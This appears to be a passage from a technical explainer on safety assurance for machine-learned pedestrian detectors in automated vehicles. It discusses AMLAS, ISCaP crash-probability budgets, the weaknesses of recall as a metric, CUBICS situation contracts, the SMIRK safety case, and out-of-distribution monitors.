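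The word "visible" excludes somewho steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead. No detector can solve that problem, so the maker has to deal with it separately, for instance by making the car slow down when it passes parked vans.

The half second also has to cover everything from the camera's exposure to when the brakes start to slow the car. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that testers may date a detection back to when the sensor recorded the data, which leaves the computing time out of the result. If the network takes 0.2 seconds, a car at 44 km/h travels another 2.4 metres before the detection arrives, so a detector that found the pedestrian at 25 metres in such a test would be too late on the street.

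### AMLAS: documenting the step from system to component

A maker also has to persuade a reviewer that this requirement is the right one and that the detector meets it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process for doing this, with an argument template for each stage.

| Stage | What the developers have to show |
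|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to fulfil |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements on the model preserve the intent of those system requirements |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | That the type of model, its settings and the training process suit the requirements |
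| 5. Verification | That the model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen, or by formal proof |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold in the vehicle, even when the model makes mistakes |

To scope the learned component, the developers start from the system's safety requirements and describe the environment, the system and the component's role in the system. They then allocate requirements to the component without mentioning any machine learning technology or metric. In the automotive example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The developers may ask less of the learned component if another component provides redundancy, as the radar does in this example. They may also rely on a human as a fallback, but then have to consider that people tend to trust automation too much.

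The top claim of the argument at this stage is that the component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. The developers support it with one branch about development and another about deployment. They only assume that the allocated requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. This division is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the derivation outside the argument. If the maker of the example car had underestimated the number of wet-night encounters by a factor of ten, the developers could complete every step of the AMLAS argument correctly and the detector would still fail ten times too often.

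In the second stage, the developers translate the allocated requirement into terms they can test on a model. Hawkins and colleagues first turn "correct position" into a size limit on the box that the detector draws around a pedestrian, which may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. They then refine this into performance and robustness requirements. The model has to place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and identify anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It also has to work in all lighting conditions expected in operation and for any pose.

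The argument for this stage again has two branches. In the first, the developers argue that the translation is valid. The evidence may be a review of the requirements by domain experts, or a simulation that tests whether a system meeting them is safe. In the second, the developers argue that the model satisfies the requirements. They treat performance and robustness separately, and support each requirement with its own test results or proof. They also have to explain what the translation left out. A deadline in milliseconds, for example, depends on the car's computer, so they cannot test it on the model alone.

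This structure makes it easy to see where a number lacks support. The example doesn't show why 0.93 is safe enough, or what happens to the pedestrians in the remaining 7%. The meaning of the number is also unclear. If accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly, and only 5% of the images contain a person, a model that never reports anyone scores 0.95 and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and note that errors differ in their consequences. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30, for example, matters less than misreading it as 70. But they leave each project to work out the consequences.

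### Counting the missed frames that lead to a crash

Salay and colleagues tried to supply this missing calculation with a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). Like BMW's engineers, they treat the tolerable probability of a crash as a risk budget. They divide it among "hazardous misperception patterns", sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in a particular driving situation. The bound for each pattern is the product of three numbers: how often the situation arises, how often the component produces the pattern in it, and how often the pattern ends in a crash.

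Salay and colleagues' case study concerns a lidar-based detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames per second. A tracker keeps a record of each detected vehicle and deletes it only after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues concluded from physics and simulation that a 0.48-second interruption in braking is enough to cause a crash if it happens at the worst moment. That interruption adds five frames to the first nine, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times to cause a crash.

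They then measured how often it misses the vehicle ahead in a single frame of the KITTI dataset. The rate was 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used upper confidence bounds of 6.7% and 11.0%. Assuming that misses in different frames are independent, they calculated the probability of at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, this probability is about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

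Almost 90% of that total comes from crowded scenes, which make up only 3.5% of the data. The detector did no worse in them, but the upper bound is much looser because there were only 67 test frames of crowded scenes, against 1,479 of ordinary ones. If more frames had brought the bound down to 6.7% as well, the total would have been less than an eighth as large. A practical benefit of the method is that the maker can see which data to collect next.

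The final ISCaP bound is a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. It can't be compared directly with the human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ in the BMW example, which is in severe injuries per hour. At 36,000 frames per hour, the bound allows about one crash every 125 hours of driving. The true rate could be far lower, because Salay and colleagues made some pessimistic assumptions, such as a stopped vehicle at every intersection. Even so, the bound alone would not justify putting this car on the road.

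Independence is the weakest assumption, as Salay and colleagues acknowledge. They consider it appropriate for typical cars, but a detector that misses an unusual-looking vehicle once will probably keep missing it. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual vehicles and leave these to future work.

### Why average recall is a poor safety requirement

Most developers still judge a detector by much simpler figures, above all recall, the share of real pedestrians it finds. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), which describes a way to recognise images in which a detector has missed someone, calls recall of persons its "primary safety metric". Recall is easy to compute and compare, and a detector with very low recall is certainly unsafe, but high recall alone does not make a detector safe.

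One reason is that a miss at 80 metres and a miss at 15 metres count the same. At 80 metres on a wet street, the example car at 50 km/h has another three and a half seconds before it must brake, which at ten frames per second gives the detector 35 more chances to find the pedestrian. At 15 metres, the car cannot stop in time even on a dry street. Suppose a test set contains 900 distant pedestrians and 100 within 25 metres. A detector that misses 50 distant pedestrians and no near ones has a recall of 95%, and so does one that misses 20 distant and 30 near.

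Recall also doesn't measure whether misses are consecutive. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians per frame, and five consecutive misses lead to a collision. If the first detector's misses are independent, it fails in a given run of five frames with a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. The second detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because they carry umbrellas, and detects the rest every time, so it fails in one encounter out of twenty.

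Real detectors are somewhere in between. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detections are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Independence is still a popular assumption because it makes the calculation easy. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) uses it to calculate from recall how many frames a detector needs to find a person. One of the AMLAS examples relies on a similar assumption. Its pedestrian detector cannot achieve the required accuracy of 80% in every frame, so the system uses the majority result from several frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but voting does not help if the same umbrella hides the pedestrian in all five.

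Scores for whole tracks have a related weakness. *The Impact of Frame-Dropping on Performance and Energy Consumption for Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) describes saving energy by skipping camera frames, but acknowledges that an averaged tracking score does not directly represent the danger of detecting something late. A car at 50 km/h that processes one frame per second travels 14 metres between frames, more than half its stopping distance on a dry road.

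### What could replace it, and at what cost

Several proposals weight each miss by its possible consequences. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies this to a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and reports nothing that isn't there. Recall is 56% and precision, the share of reported objects that are real, is 100%. The safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill. That score is reasonable for this scene, but a detector that missed only the cyclist would presumably also get zero, so the score does little to help choose between the two. Averaging over many scenes gives finer distinctions, but the average can hide dangerous misses. *EPSM* (2025) reports a mean object safety score of about 0.7, with individual results as low as 0.02 where the detector missed highly critical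 objects.

Another approach is to leave out objects that don't matter. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023) counts an object only if the car must respond to it under minimum rules of behaviour, with allowances for uncertainty. The result does not depend on a particular planner, but people must first agree on the minimum rules, and more cautious allowances keep more harmless objects in the count. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) concentrates on pedestrians near the vehicle and uses fixed rules to sort the errors of 44 networks into categories. This takes less work, but "near" should depend on speed and grip. At 50 km/h, the example car can stop in time for a pedestrian 28 metres ahead on a dry street, but not on a wet one.

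The position of the reported box also matters. The usual metrics measure how much it overlaps with the true box, or how far apart the two are. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that these metrics treat many kinds of error alike, although a box that cuts off the side of an obstacle facing the car is more dangerous. The paper proposes a metric based on simple geometric constraints and checks it against collision rates in simulation. Other researchers feed the detections to a planner and measure how its decisions change. This is closer to what we want to know, but developers need access to the planner and have to repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes.

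A requirement on consecutive misses has to cover sequences of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) introduces a formal logic in which engineers can state, for example, that a car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame must also exist in the previous one. A program can then search recordings for violations. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the ISCaP limits of nine misses to lose the track and five more to crash, and counts only misses in a region of interest. These limits are specific to one vehicle, so the total of 14 would change with a different tracker or weaker brakes.

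Even a requirement that counts whole encounters can be too crude if it scores each one only as a pass or a fail. Suppose the example car is doing 44 km/h on a wet night and its detector reports a pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 25. This counts as a failure, but the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h instead of 44, which is much less likely to kill. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle and calculate the impact speed from it. This method also requires a model of how injuries depend on impact speed, and such models have their own errors.

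The biggest drawback of counting encounters is that it requires more data. At ten frames per second, a five-second approach yields 50 frames but only one encounter. A million labelled frames of pedestrians in the car's path, which is a large test set for measuring recall, would therefore contain 20,000 encounters. If 2% of those took place on wet nights, the maker would have 400 wet-night encounters. Even if the detector failed in none of them, 400 would be too few to show that it fails in at most three of every 1,000.

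## Finding out where the learned component can be relied on

The requirement on the example detector mentions wet nights, but the detector receives an array of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. Some arrays that an engineer would label "pedestrian, clear day" may still make the detector fail. In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers who rely too heavily on a human description of the conditions will gain false confidence and miss safety problems.

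Describing the operating conditions works well for ordinary parts. If a pump has to work between −20°C and 40°C, engineers can design it for that range and use a thermometer to check when it leaves the range. The approach also suits human operators, who understand the conditions in roughly the same way as the designers. Engineers can't design a neural network for a set of conditions or check when it has left them in the same way, and it doesn't interpret those conditions as people do. Ryan and McDermid show a picture in which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labels street art on a building as a bus. Nobody could have predicted that error from a description of the weather, lighting and road type.

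According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, clothing that makes pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. A manufacturer that assumed that whatever is easy for people to see is also easy for the car to detect might have tested reflective jackets last. The result concerns whole braking systems, so it doesn't show whether a learned component was at fault.

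*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the distinction more formally, separating the distribution of conditions in the world from the distribution of each sensor's data. A camera and a lidar on the same car can face the same distribution of conditions, but their data usually have different distributions, so a maker who has shown that the camera copes with rain has learned little about whether the lidar does.

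### Interrogating the network

Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers use the human description to design the component, then "interrogate" the trained network to find out where it actually works. Engineers would add any gaps between the description and their findings to the safety analysis. They would first look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if a gap is severe and they have no better way to deal with it. They would also monitor for the gaps they found, rather than assume that fog and rain are the hard cases.

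The paper reports no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. One obstacle they acknowledge is that someone has to translate what the network does back into terms a safety engineer can use.

This translation is awkward with existing tools. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) compares several methods for finding groups of images on which a network often fails. One of them, Spotlight, finds such groups but does not describe them, so an engineer has to look at the images and guess what they have in common. The paper's own method, which it applies to a detector trained on street scenes, searches along dimensions that people have chosen in advance. Its results are easier to act on, but it cannot find a weakness along a dimension that nobody chose, such as reflective clothing if that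 was left off the list.

The proposal is therefore more useful for finding entries missing from the ODD than for replacing it. A manufacturer still needs a description in human terms, because route planners, weather forecasts and regulators all use such descriptions.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A more mathematical approach starts from the inputs themselves. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide everything a classifier might receive into small cells. The probability that it gets the next input wrong is then

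λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets a random input from that cell wrong, and the sum runs over all cells. "Op" stands for operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

The same sum works for coarse cells such as weather and time of day. For the example car, with invented figures, it might look like this:

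| Situation | Share of encounters | Failures per 1,000 encounters | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Wet day | 13% | 1 | 0.13 |
| Dry night | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Wet night | 2% | 20 | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | – | 1.18 |

On wet nights, where the limit of three failures per 1,000 applies, the detector fails at almost seven times that rate. The total is only about 1.2 per 1,000 because wet nights make up 2% of encounters, though they account for a third of the failures.

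Dong and colleagues use far smaller cells. They find the smallest distance in the dataset between two inputs with different correct answers, and choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. They then estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the collected data into a density, test random inputs from each cell, and add up the results.

They demonstrate this on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The classifier got 1.8% of the ordinary test points wrong, while the cell model put the probability of an error at 0.49%. A plain average over the cells would have given 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how common points are in them gives a higher figure because the errors cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where points are also common. The paper's upper bound, at 97.5% confidence, is barely above the estimate,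 but this is right only if the figure printed as the variance is really the standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images are much harder to divide into cells, because a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each in two would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. For images of this size from a simulated underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image to eight numbers, used those to estimate the frequencies, and tested a random sample of cells around existing images. The result mainly describes how the network behaves close to images the maker already has, so it provides little evidence about umbrellas if none of those images shows one.

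The model rests on seven assumptions, all of which could cause trouble for a pedestrian detector:

| Assumption | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct answers are a minimum distance apart, and the data show how far | A person in dark clothes at night may differ from an empty street by only a few pixel values |
| The data have the same proportions as real use | Makers collect extra images of rare, dangerous situations |
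| All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct answer | The estimated distance may be too large |
| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | It may miss every pedestrian of a certain kind |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Glare and raindrops change images in regular patterns |
| The estimates for different cells and their frequencies are independent | Low sun affects many cells at once |
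| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of cells | The estimated frequencies may be a larger source of error |

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold in practice, that the fourth is a strong assumption if the network has "failure regions", and that independence is hard to justify. The fourth is the most worrying for safety because of how the model treats a cell with no labelled data.

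In such a cell, Dong and colleagues treat the network's most frequent answer as correct. If the network overlooks everyone under an umbrella, they count the cell as error-free.

The model also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave tracking, the position of the detected object and the timing of the detection to later work, and a car needs all three to brake in time.

### CUBICS: a contract for each situation

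In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp return to cells that people can name. Each cell is a situation within the ODD, defined by a combination of values such as "rain, night", and they assume that the component's failure rate is roughly constant within it. Each situation has a contract. Its assumptions record how likely the car is to be in that situation, and its guarantee records how well the evidence supports the claim that the component works there.

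The guarantee consists of three numbers that add up to one. After r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. Herd and colleagues get a single expected success rate by adding half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). BMW's engineers used the same cautious estimate for their sensors. A further calculation combines the guarantees into one figure for the component, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

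The evidence can come from tests or from cars in which the component runs without controlling anything. When the situation is uncertain, the car divides each result among the contracts for the possible situations, in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the estimated probability of rain is 80% and the detector misses a person, the miss counts as 0.8 of a failure under the contract for rain and 0.2 under the contract for dry weather.

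This rule can blur the differences the method is supposed to reveal. Suppose that fog accounts for 1% of encounters, that the detector fails in half of those and 2% of the others, and that the car always gives the true weather a probability of 80%. Out of 1,000 encounters, the fog contract receives the equivalent of 8 encounters from fog and 198 from clear weather. Its estimated failure rate settles at about 4% instead of 50%. A weather classifier that took the rarity of fog into account would do better, but the maker would have to show that it does.

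Herd and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated component with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, but those for rarer situations were less certain. The simulation always revealed the true situation, so this test did not cover the divided updates.

They then trained YOLOv12, a recent detector, on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. They scored it on the 10,000 validation images, counting each labelled person as one trial:

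| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure is based on 24,650 people and looks very certain, but it does not indicate the result in fog. It is also no worse than the figure for clear days, so clear daytime conditions were not especially easy for this detector. Rain at night worsened its result by only seven percentage points.

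Recombining the estimates for each situation gives the same expected recall as the pooled estimate, 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The recall is the same because the weights come from the same images. For a car in a foggier city, the maker would have to replace those weights with the frequency of each situation on that city's streets.

### What 22 people in fog can support

Taken at face value, 5 detections out of 22 are enough to show that recall here is well below the pooled 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 45%. If the true recall were 65%, so few detections would occur less than once in 10,000 samples of this size. The sample is much too small to determine whether recall is closer to 10% or 40%.

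But that calculation treats the 22 people as independent. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) counts only one image labelled as foggy at dawn or dusk in the BDD100K validation set. If Herd and colleagues used the same labels, all 22 people are in that one image. They may be a distant crowd that the detector would also have missed in sunshine. In that case, the result supports almost no conclusion about fog, and an uncertainty of 0.083 is far too low.

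The validation set contains only 13 foggy images in total, and *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) left them out of its tests because they were too few to be representative. Only 130 of the almost 70,000 training images are foggy, so the network has had little opportunity to learn what people look like in fog.

Wrong labels distort estimates most where evidence is scarce. Herd and colleagues tested their effect by moving as much as half of the clear-day results into other situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, changed moderately, while the one for foggy dawns changed visibly even when a small share was moved. This is because 1% of the clear-day results is about 42 people, almost twice as many as the fog contract contains. Adding them would raise its expected recall from 0.25 to about 0.51.

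By Herd and colleagues' formula, such mislabelling should reduce the uncertainty of the fog contract, here from 0.083 to 0.030, because the misplaced people count as extra evidence, although they write that the uncertainty increases. The maker would then have a figure that is too good, with too little uncertainty. For the example car, checking the labels of a few dozen rare images by hand would protect against this with little effort.

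Even if recall were known exactly for each situation, it would not be a hazard rate (the number of dangerous events per hour). CUBICS still has the weaknesses of average recall. It counts missed detections equally whether they are near or distant, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, and ignores whether they are consecutive.

In bad weather, misses are likely to come in a row, because a car in fog will usually still be in fog a second later. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) assumes independence over time in its risk analysis but concedes that this is unrealistic, partly because the surroundings change little from one sample to the next.

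CUBICS also leaves out the other figures needed to calculate a hazard rate, such as how often pedestrians step into the car's path. Herd and colleagues have not yet connected the contracts of several components. They warn that the number of situations grows very quickly as the maker adds conditions, and that the method does not cover any situation nobody has defined.

### SMIRK: a complete safety case for a tiny envelope

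Four years before CUBICS, the Swedish group of Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a full safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system they built in a commercial driving simulator. They followed AMLAS, produced all 34 documents it specifies, and released the system's code, data and safety argument. They stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real car.

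Its ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision, the detector determines whether it is a pedestrian. A second network, an anomaly detector, then rejects detections that look unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

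Borg and colleagues generated about 5,000 simulated scenes using eight human figures and five geometric shapes. They kept some figures out of the training data, and engineers who had not developed the network used three of these for the final check. Each image contained at most one person:

| Measure, as a share of images | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
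| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. The anomaly detector solved that problem but also rejected real people, and misses within 50 metres rose almost eighteenfold. Borg and colleagues accepted the increase because the result was still within the limit. But that limit is loose. They adapted it from earlier research, and the 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance.

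A fourth requirement, as written, was that at least 99% of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences had two or more, which breaks the requirement. This still appears as a pass in the results table because the limit there is 3% instead of 1%.

Adding the anomaly detector also raised the number of missed men from 54 to 2,600, while missed women rose only from 74 to 87. The only man in the final test data was a construction worker, and the anomaly detector apparently flagged him because he looked too different from the office workers and casually dressed people in the training data. Borg and colleagues chose their groups partly to check fairness between the sexes, but his clothes probably caused this difference.

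The detector was also weak on people at the edge of the image, missing 16% of them even without the anomaly detector. There were 165 such misses, the same number as within 50 metres, so these are probably the same images. The car has the least time to brake for a person who enters the picture at close range.

Borg and colleagues tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The system started braking at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had barely slowed down when it hit them. The component had met its requirement, so both scenarios counted towards a successful verdict.

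SMIRK remains valuable because outsiders can check it this closely. Its biggest limitation is the simulator. The scenes contained only what someone had put in them, the shapes were the only objects the detector could confuse with people, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues suggested that others extend the ODD, move the system to other simulators and compare the results with real tests.

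Later research has addressed parts of this agenda. The 2023 work on emergency braking chose its anomaly detector according to the risk for the whole system, but also relied on simulated data. It warns that the calculated risk is invalid if the data lack the mix of rare cases found in real driving. CUBICS uses real photographs and presents the evidence for each situation, but its detector is not part of a car or a complete safety case.

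### Collect data, retrain or shrink the envelope

Suppose the maker of the example car finds the same result, 5 out of 22, in its own tests. The ODD excludes snow but does not mention fog, so the car is allowed to drive in fog. The maker can collect more data, retrain the detector or remove fog from the envelope.

Herd and colleagues suggest looking at the uncertainty first, then improving the model if plenty of evidence shows low recall, or running more tests if the evidence is thin. They count foggy dawns as a case of thin evidence, and recommend either restricting the car's use in those conditions or prioritizing data collection. That is sensible with perhaps one photograph to go on, because the maker does not yet understand the weakness that retraining would be meant to fix.

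Collecting enough data is slow. To show with 95% confidence that the detector fails in at most 3 of 1,000 encounters, the maker needs about 1,000 independent encounters without a failure. A thousand people in a few photographs would not count as independent encounters. Some researchers make up for missing weather conditions by editing images, as *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) does with a generative model. Artificial fog may help with training, but before using it as test evidence, the maker has to show that the detector fails on it in the same way as on real fog, which again requires images of real fog.

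Retraining makes sense once the maker knows that the weakness is real and has suitable images, but it can make the detector worse elsewhere. Dong and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector for a small ground robot to withstand deliberately disturbed images, and its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. After retraining, the maker has to measure every situation again, including those that were fine before, because the old results come from a different network. CUBICS in its current form would still give those results full weight.

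Removing fog from the envelope is the quickest option, and the right one until there is better evidence. The maker loses some service on foggy mornings. As with any excluded weather, the maker must also show that the car recognises fog and stops safely.

The maker can exclude a condition from the operating envelope only if the car can avoid it. The maker can keep the car off foggy streets, but it can't keep people in reflective jackets or under umbrellas from crossing the road. If the detector is weak at recognizing such people, the maker has to improve it, add a sensor that does not share the weakness, or limit the car's speed so that it can still avoid a person it detects late.

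## Detecting that the envelope is being left, and what happens then

If the maker removes fog from the envelope, the example car has to recognise fog and respond to it safely. To handle exits like this, it needs both a condition monitor and an input monitor. The condition monitor checks the car and its surroundings, including sensor health, rainfall and road type. The input monitor checks for abnormal images reaching the learned component and for abnormal confidence in the component's output. The input monitor is needed because a street can meet every condition in the ODD and still produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

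### Checking the conditions

The rain rule for the example car describes a small condition monitor. The software compares the sensor readings with a limit and combines the result with other conditions, such as the time of day, to work out whether the car is still inside its envelope.

Checks on sensor health follow the same steps. The software can check that a new camera image arrives every tenth of a second, that the edge of the bonnet appears in the right place, and that the camera and radar data match for the vehicle ahead. If the bonnet has moved in the image, the camera has probably slipped in its mounting.

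A condition monitor misses any condition that isn't on its list, such as the flooded underpass, and it can be wrong about the conditions that are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as one fault that can change a system's data. As a precaution against snow, the example car ends the trip if it is raining and the temperature is below 3°C. Such a mix-up could disable that precaution, because software written for Celsius would treat a reading of 32°F, the freezing point of water, as 32°C.

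Some conditions also begin too suddenly for the car to respond in time. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists local fog banks and flash ice among the changes that can make a vehicle fail within its ODD. If the example car measures fog only at its own position and takes two seconds to confirm it, the car travels 28 metres into the fog bank before it responds.

### Checking the input

An input monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data used to train and test the component. It calculates a score for each image and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Hodge and colleagues review dozens of ways to calculate the score, most of which use the network's confidence, the distance from the training data, the error in rebuilding the image, or the disagreement between several predictions.

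The simplest method uses confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer k a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest share is too small. In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, this method did best overall, although no method was best for every dataset and network.

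Its weakness is that the shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a network has to choose between a bus, a car and a pedestrian. Scores of 6, 1 and 1 give the bus a share of 98.7%, but so do scores of −4, −9 and −9, even though none of the three classes fits well. Some methods avoid this by using the raw scores instead. But neither version helps much if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, because the monitor then has no detection whose confidence it could check.

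Distance methods can assess the whole image. Before the network gives an answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers, called features. The maker calculates the average μ of these lists over the training images, and their covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a new image with features z, the Mahalanobis distance is

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

A deviation adds more to the distance if the training images rarely deviated in that direction. However, the distance will be small if the network gives an unfamiliar object almost the same features as a familiar one. A monitor that relies on the network's features can therefore fail on the same objects as the network.

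SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, detected anomalies with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. The detector used the rebuilding error, which is the difference between the original image and the restored one. This error should be smaller for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, but Hodge and colleagues report that the method is less accurate for images at the edge of the familiar data.

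Engineers can measure disagreement by running several networks on the same image, or by running one network several times with different parts switched off at random (Monte Carlo dropout). Hodge and colleagues consider these approximations good enough for verification and for systems with low safety demands, but not for most safety-critical uses on the road.

All of these methods need a threshold, and Hodge and colleagues want makers to state the requirement as a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. The maker can estimate the false-alarm rate from ordinary driving. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. A monitor may flag nearly all images of snow as unfamiliar but few of people in unusual clothes.

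An unfamiliar image is not always dangerous. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under a black ceiling, but its network may become very uncertain. They would like monitors to ignore differences that do not affect the task, which is difficult because someone first has to establish which differences do.

Detection speed also matters. If an alarm arrives 0.3 seconds after the image, the example car has travelled another four metres at 50 km/h. Few of the papers in the review report how long their method takes, and even fewer give a worst-case time.

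### Exits that the monitors miss

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign reader to show where the two kinds of monitor differ. If the car is built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the network may not have learned it from the few images available. Because of how the developers trained it, the network may also have failed to learn a sign that had plenty of images. An input monitor will have the most trouble flagging that last sign because it resembles the training images.

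For the example car, the gaps might look like this:

| Situation | Condition monitor | Input monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain begins at night | Detects it after a short delay | May detect it, if few training images show heavy rain |
| Black ice under a clear sky | Has only the temperature to go on | Misses it, because the street looks normal |
| The car turns into an unmapped street | Detects it from the car's position | Misses it, because the street looks like any other |
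| A pedestrian wears a carnival costume | Misses it | May detect it |
| A pedestrian resembles people in the training data whom the network never learned to detect | Misses it | Probably misses it |

Neither monitor solves the last problem, so the maker has to find such pedestrians by testing the detector.

### Linking uncertainty to the hazard analysis

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to combine the two kinds of monitor. Their test case is a car that parks itself while the driver walks away. The car must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving.

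The analysis starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and lists the events that lead to it and follow from it. It arranges these events in a fault tree and attaches measurable conditions to them. For example, rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed affect detection, while a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking. This gives the maker a reason for including each attribute in the ODD.

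They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. Experts fill in the tables at first, and data from simulation or operation can refine them later. The network also includes the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of the tests and the detector's uncertainty, which they measure with Monte Carlo dropout. If the car detects rain, the software sets the weather variable to "rainy" and recalculates how much confidence the evidence supports.

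The idea makes sense, because a slightly uncertain detector is more worrying in fog than on a clear day, but the quality of the score depends on its inputs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure completeness by dividing the number of times relevant scenarios appear in the dataset by the total number of samples. This doesn't account for variety within a scenario, so if the relevant scenario is rain, a million photographs of the same rainy street would score 100%.

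Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance tried the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A simulated car with a camera and lidar drove while a script changed the weather, and the software calculated confidence scores from the weather, the type of road and the speed. They report no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and do not compare low scores with actual misses. The test therefore shows that a car can calculate such a score as it drives, but not that the score gives a useful warning.

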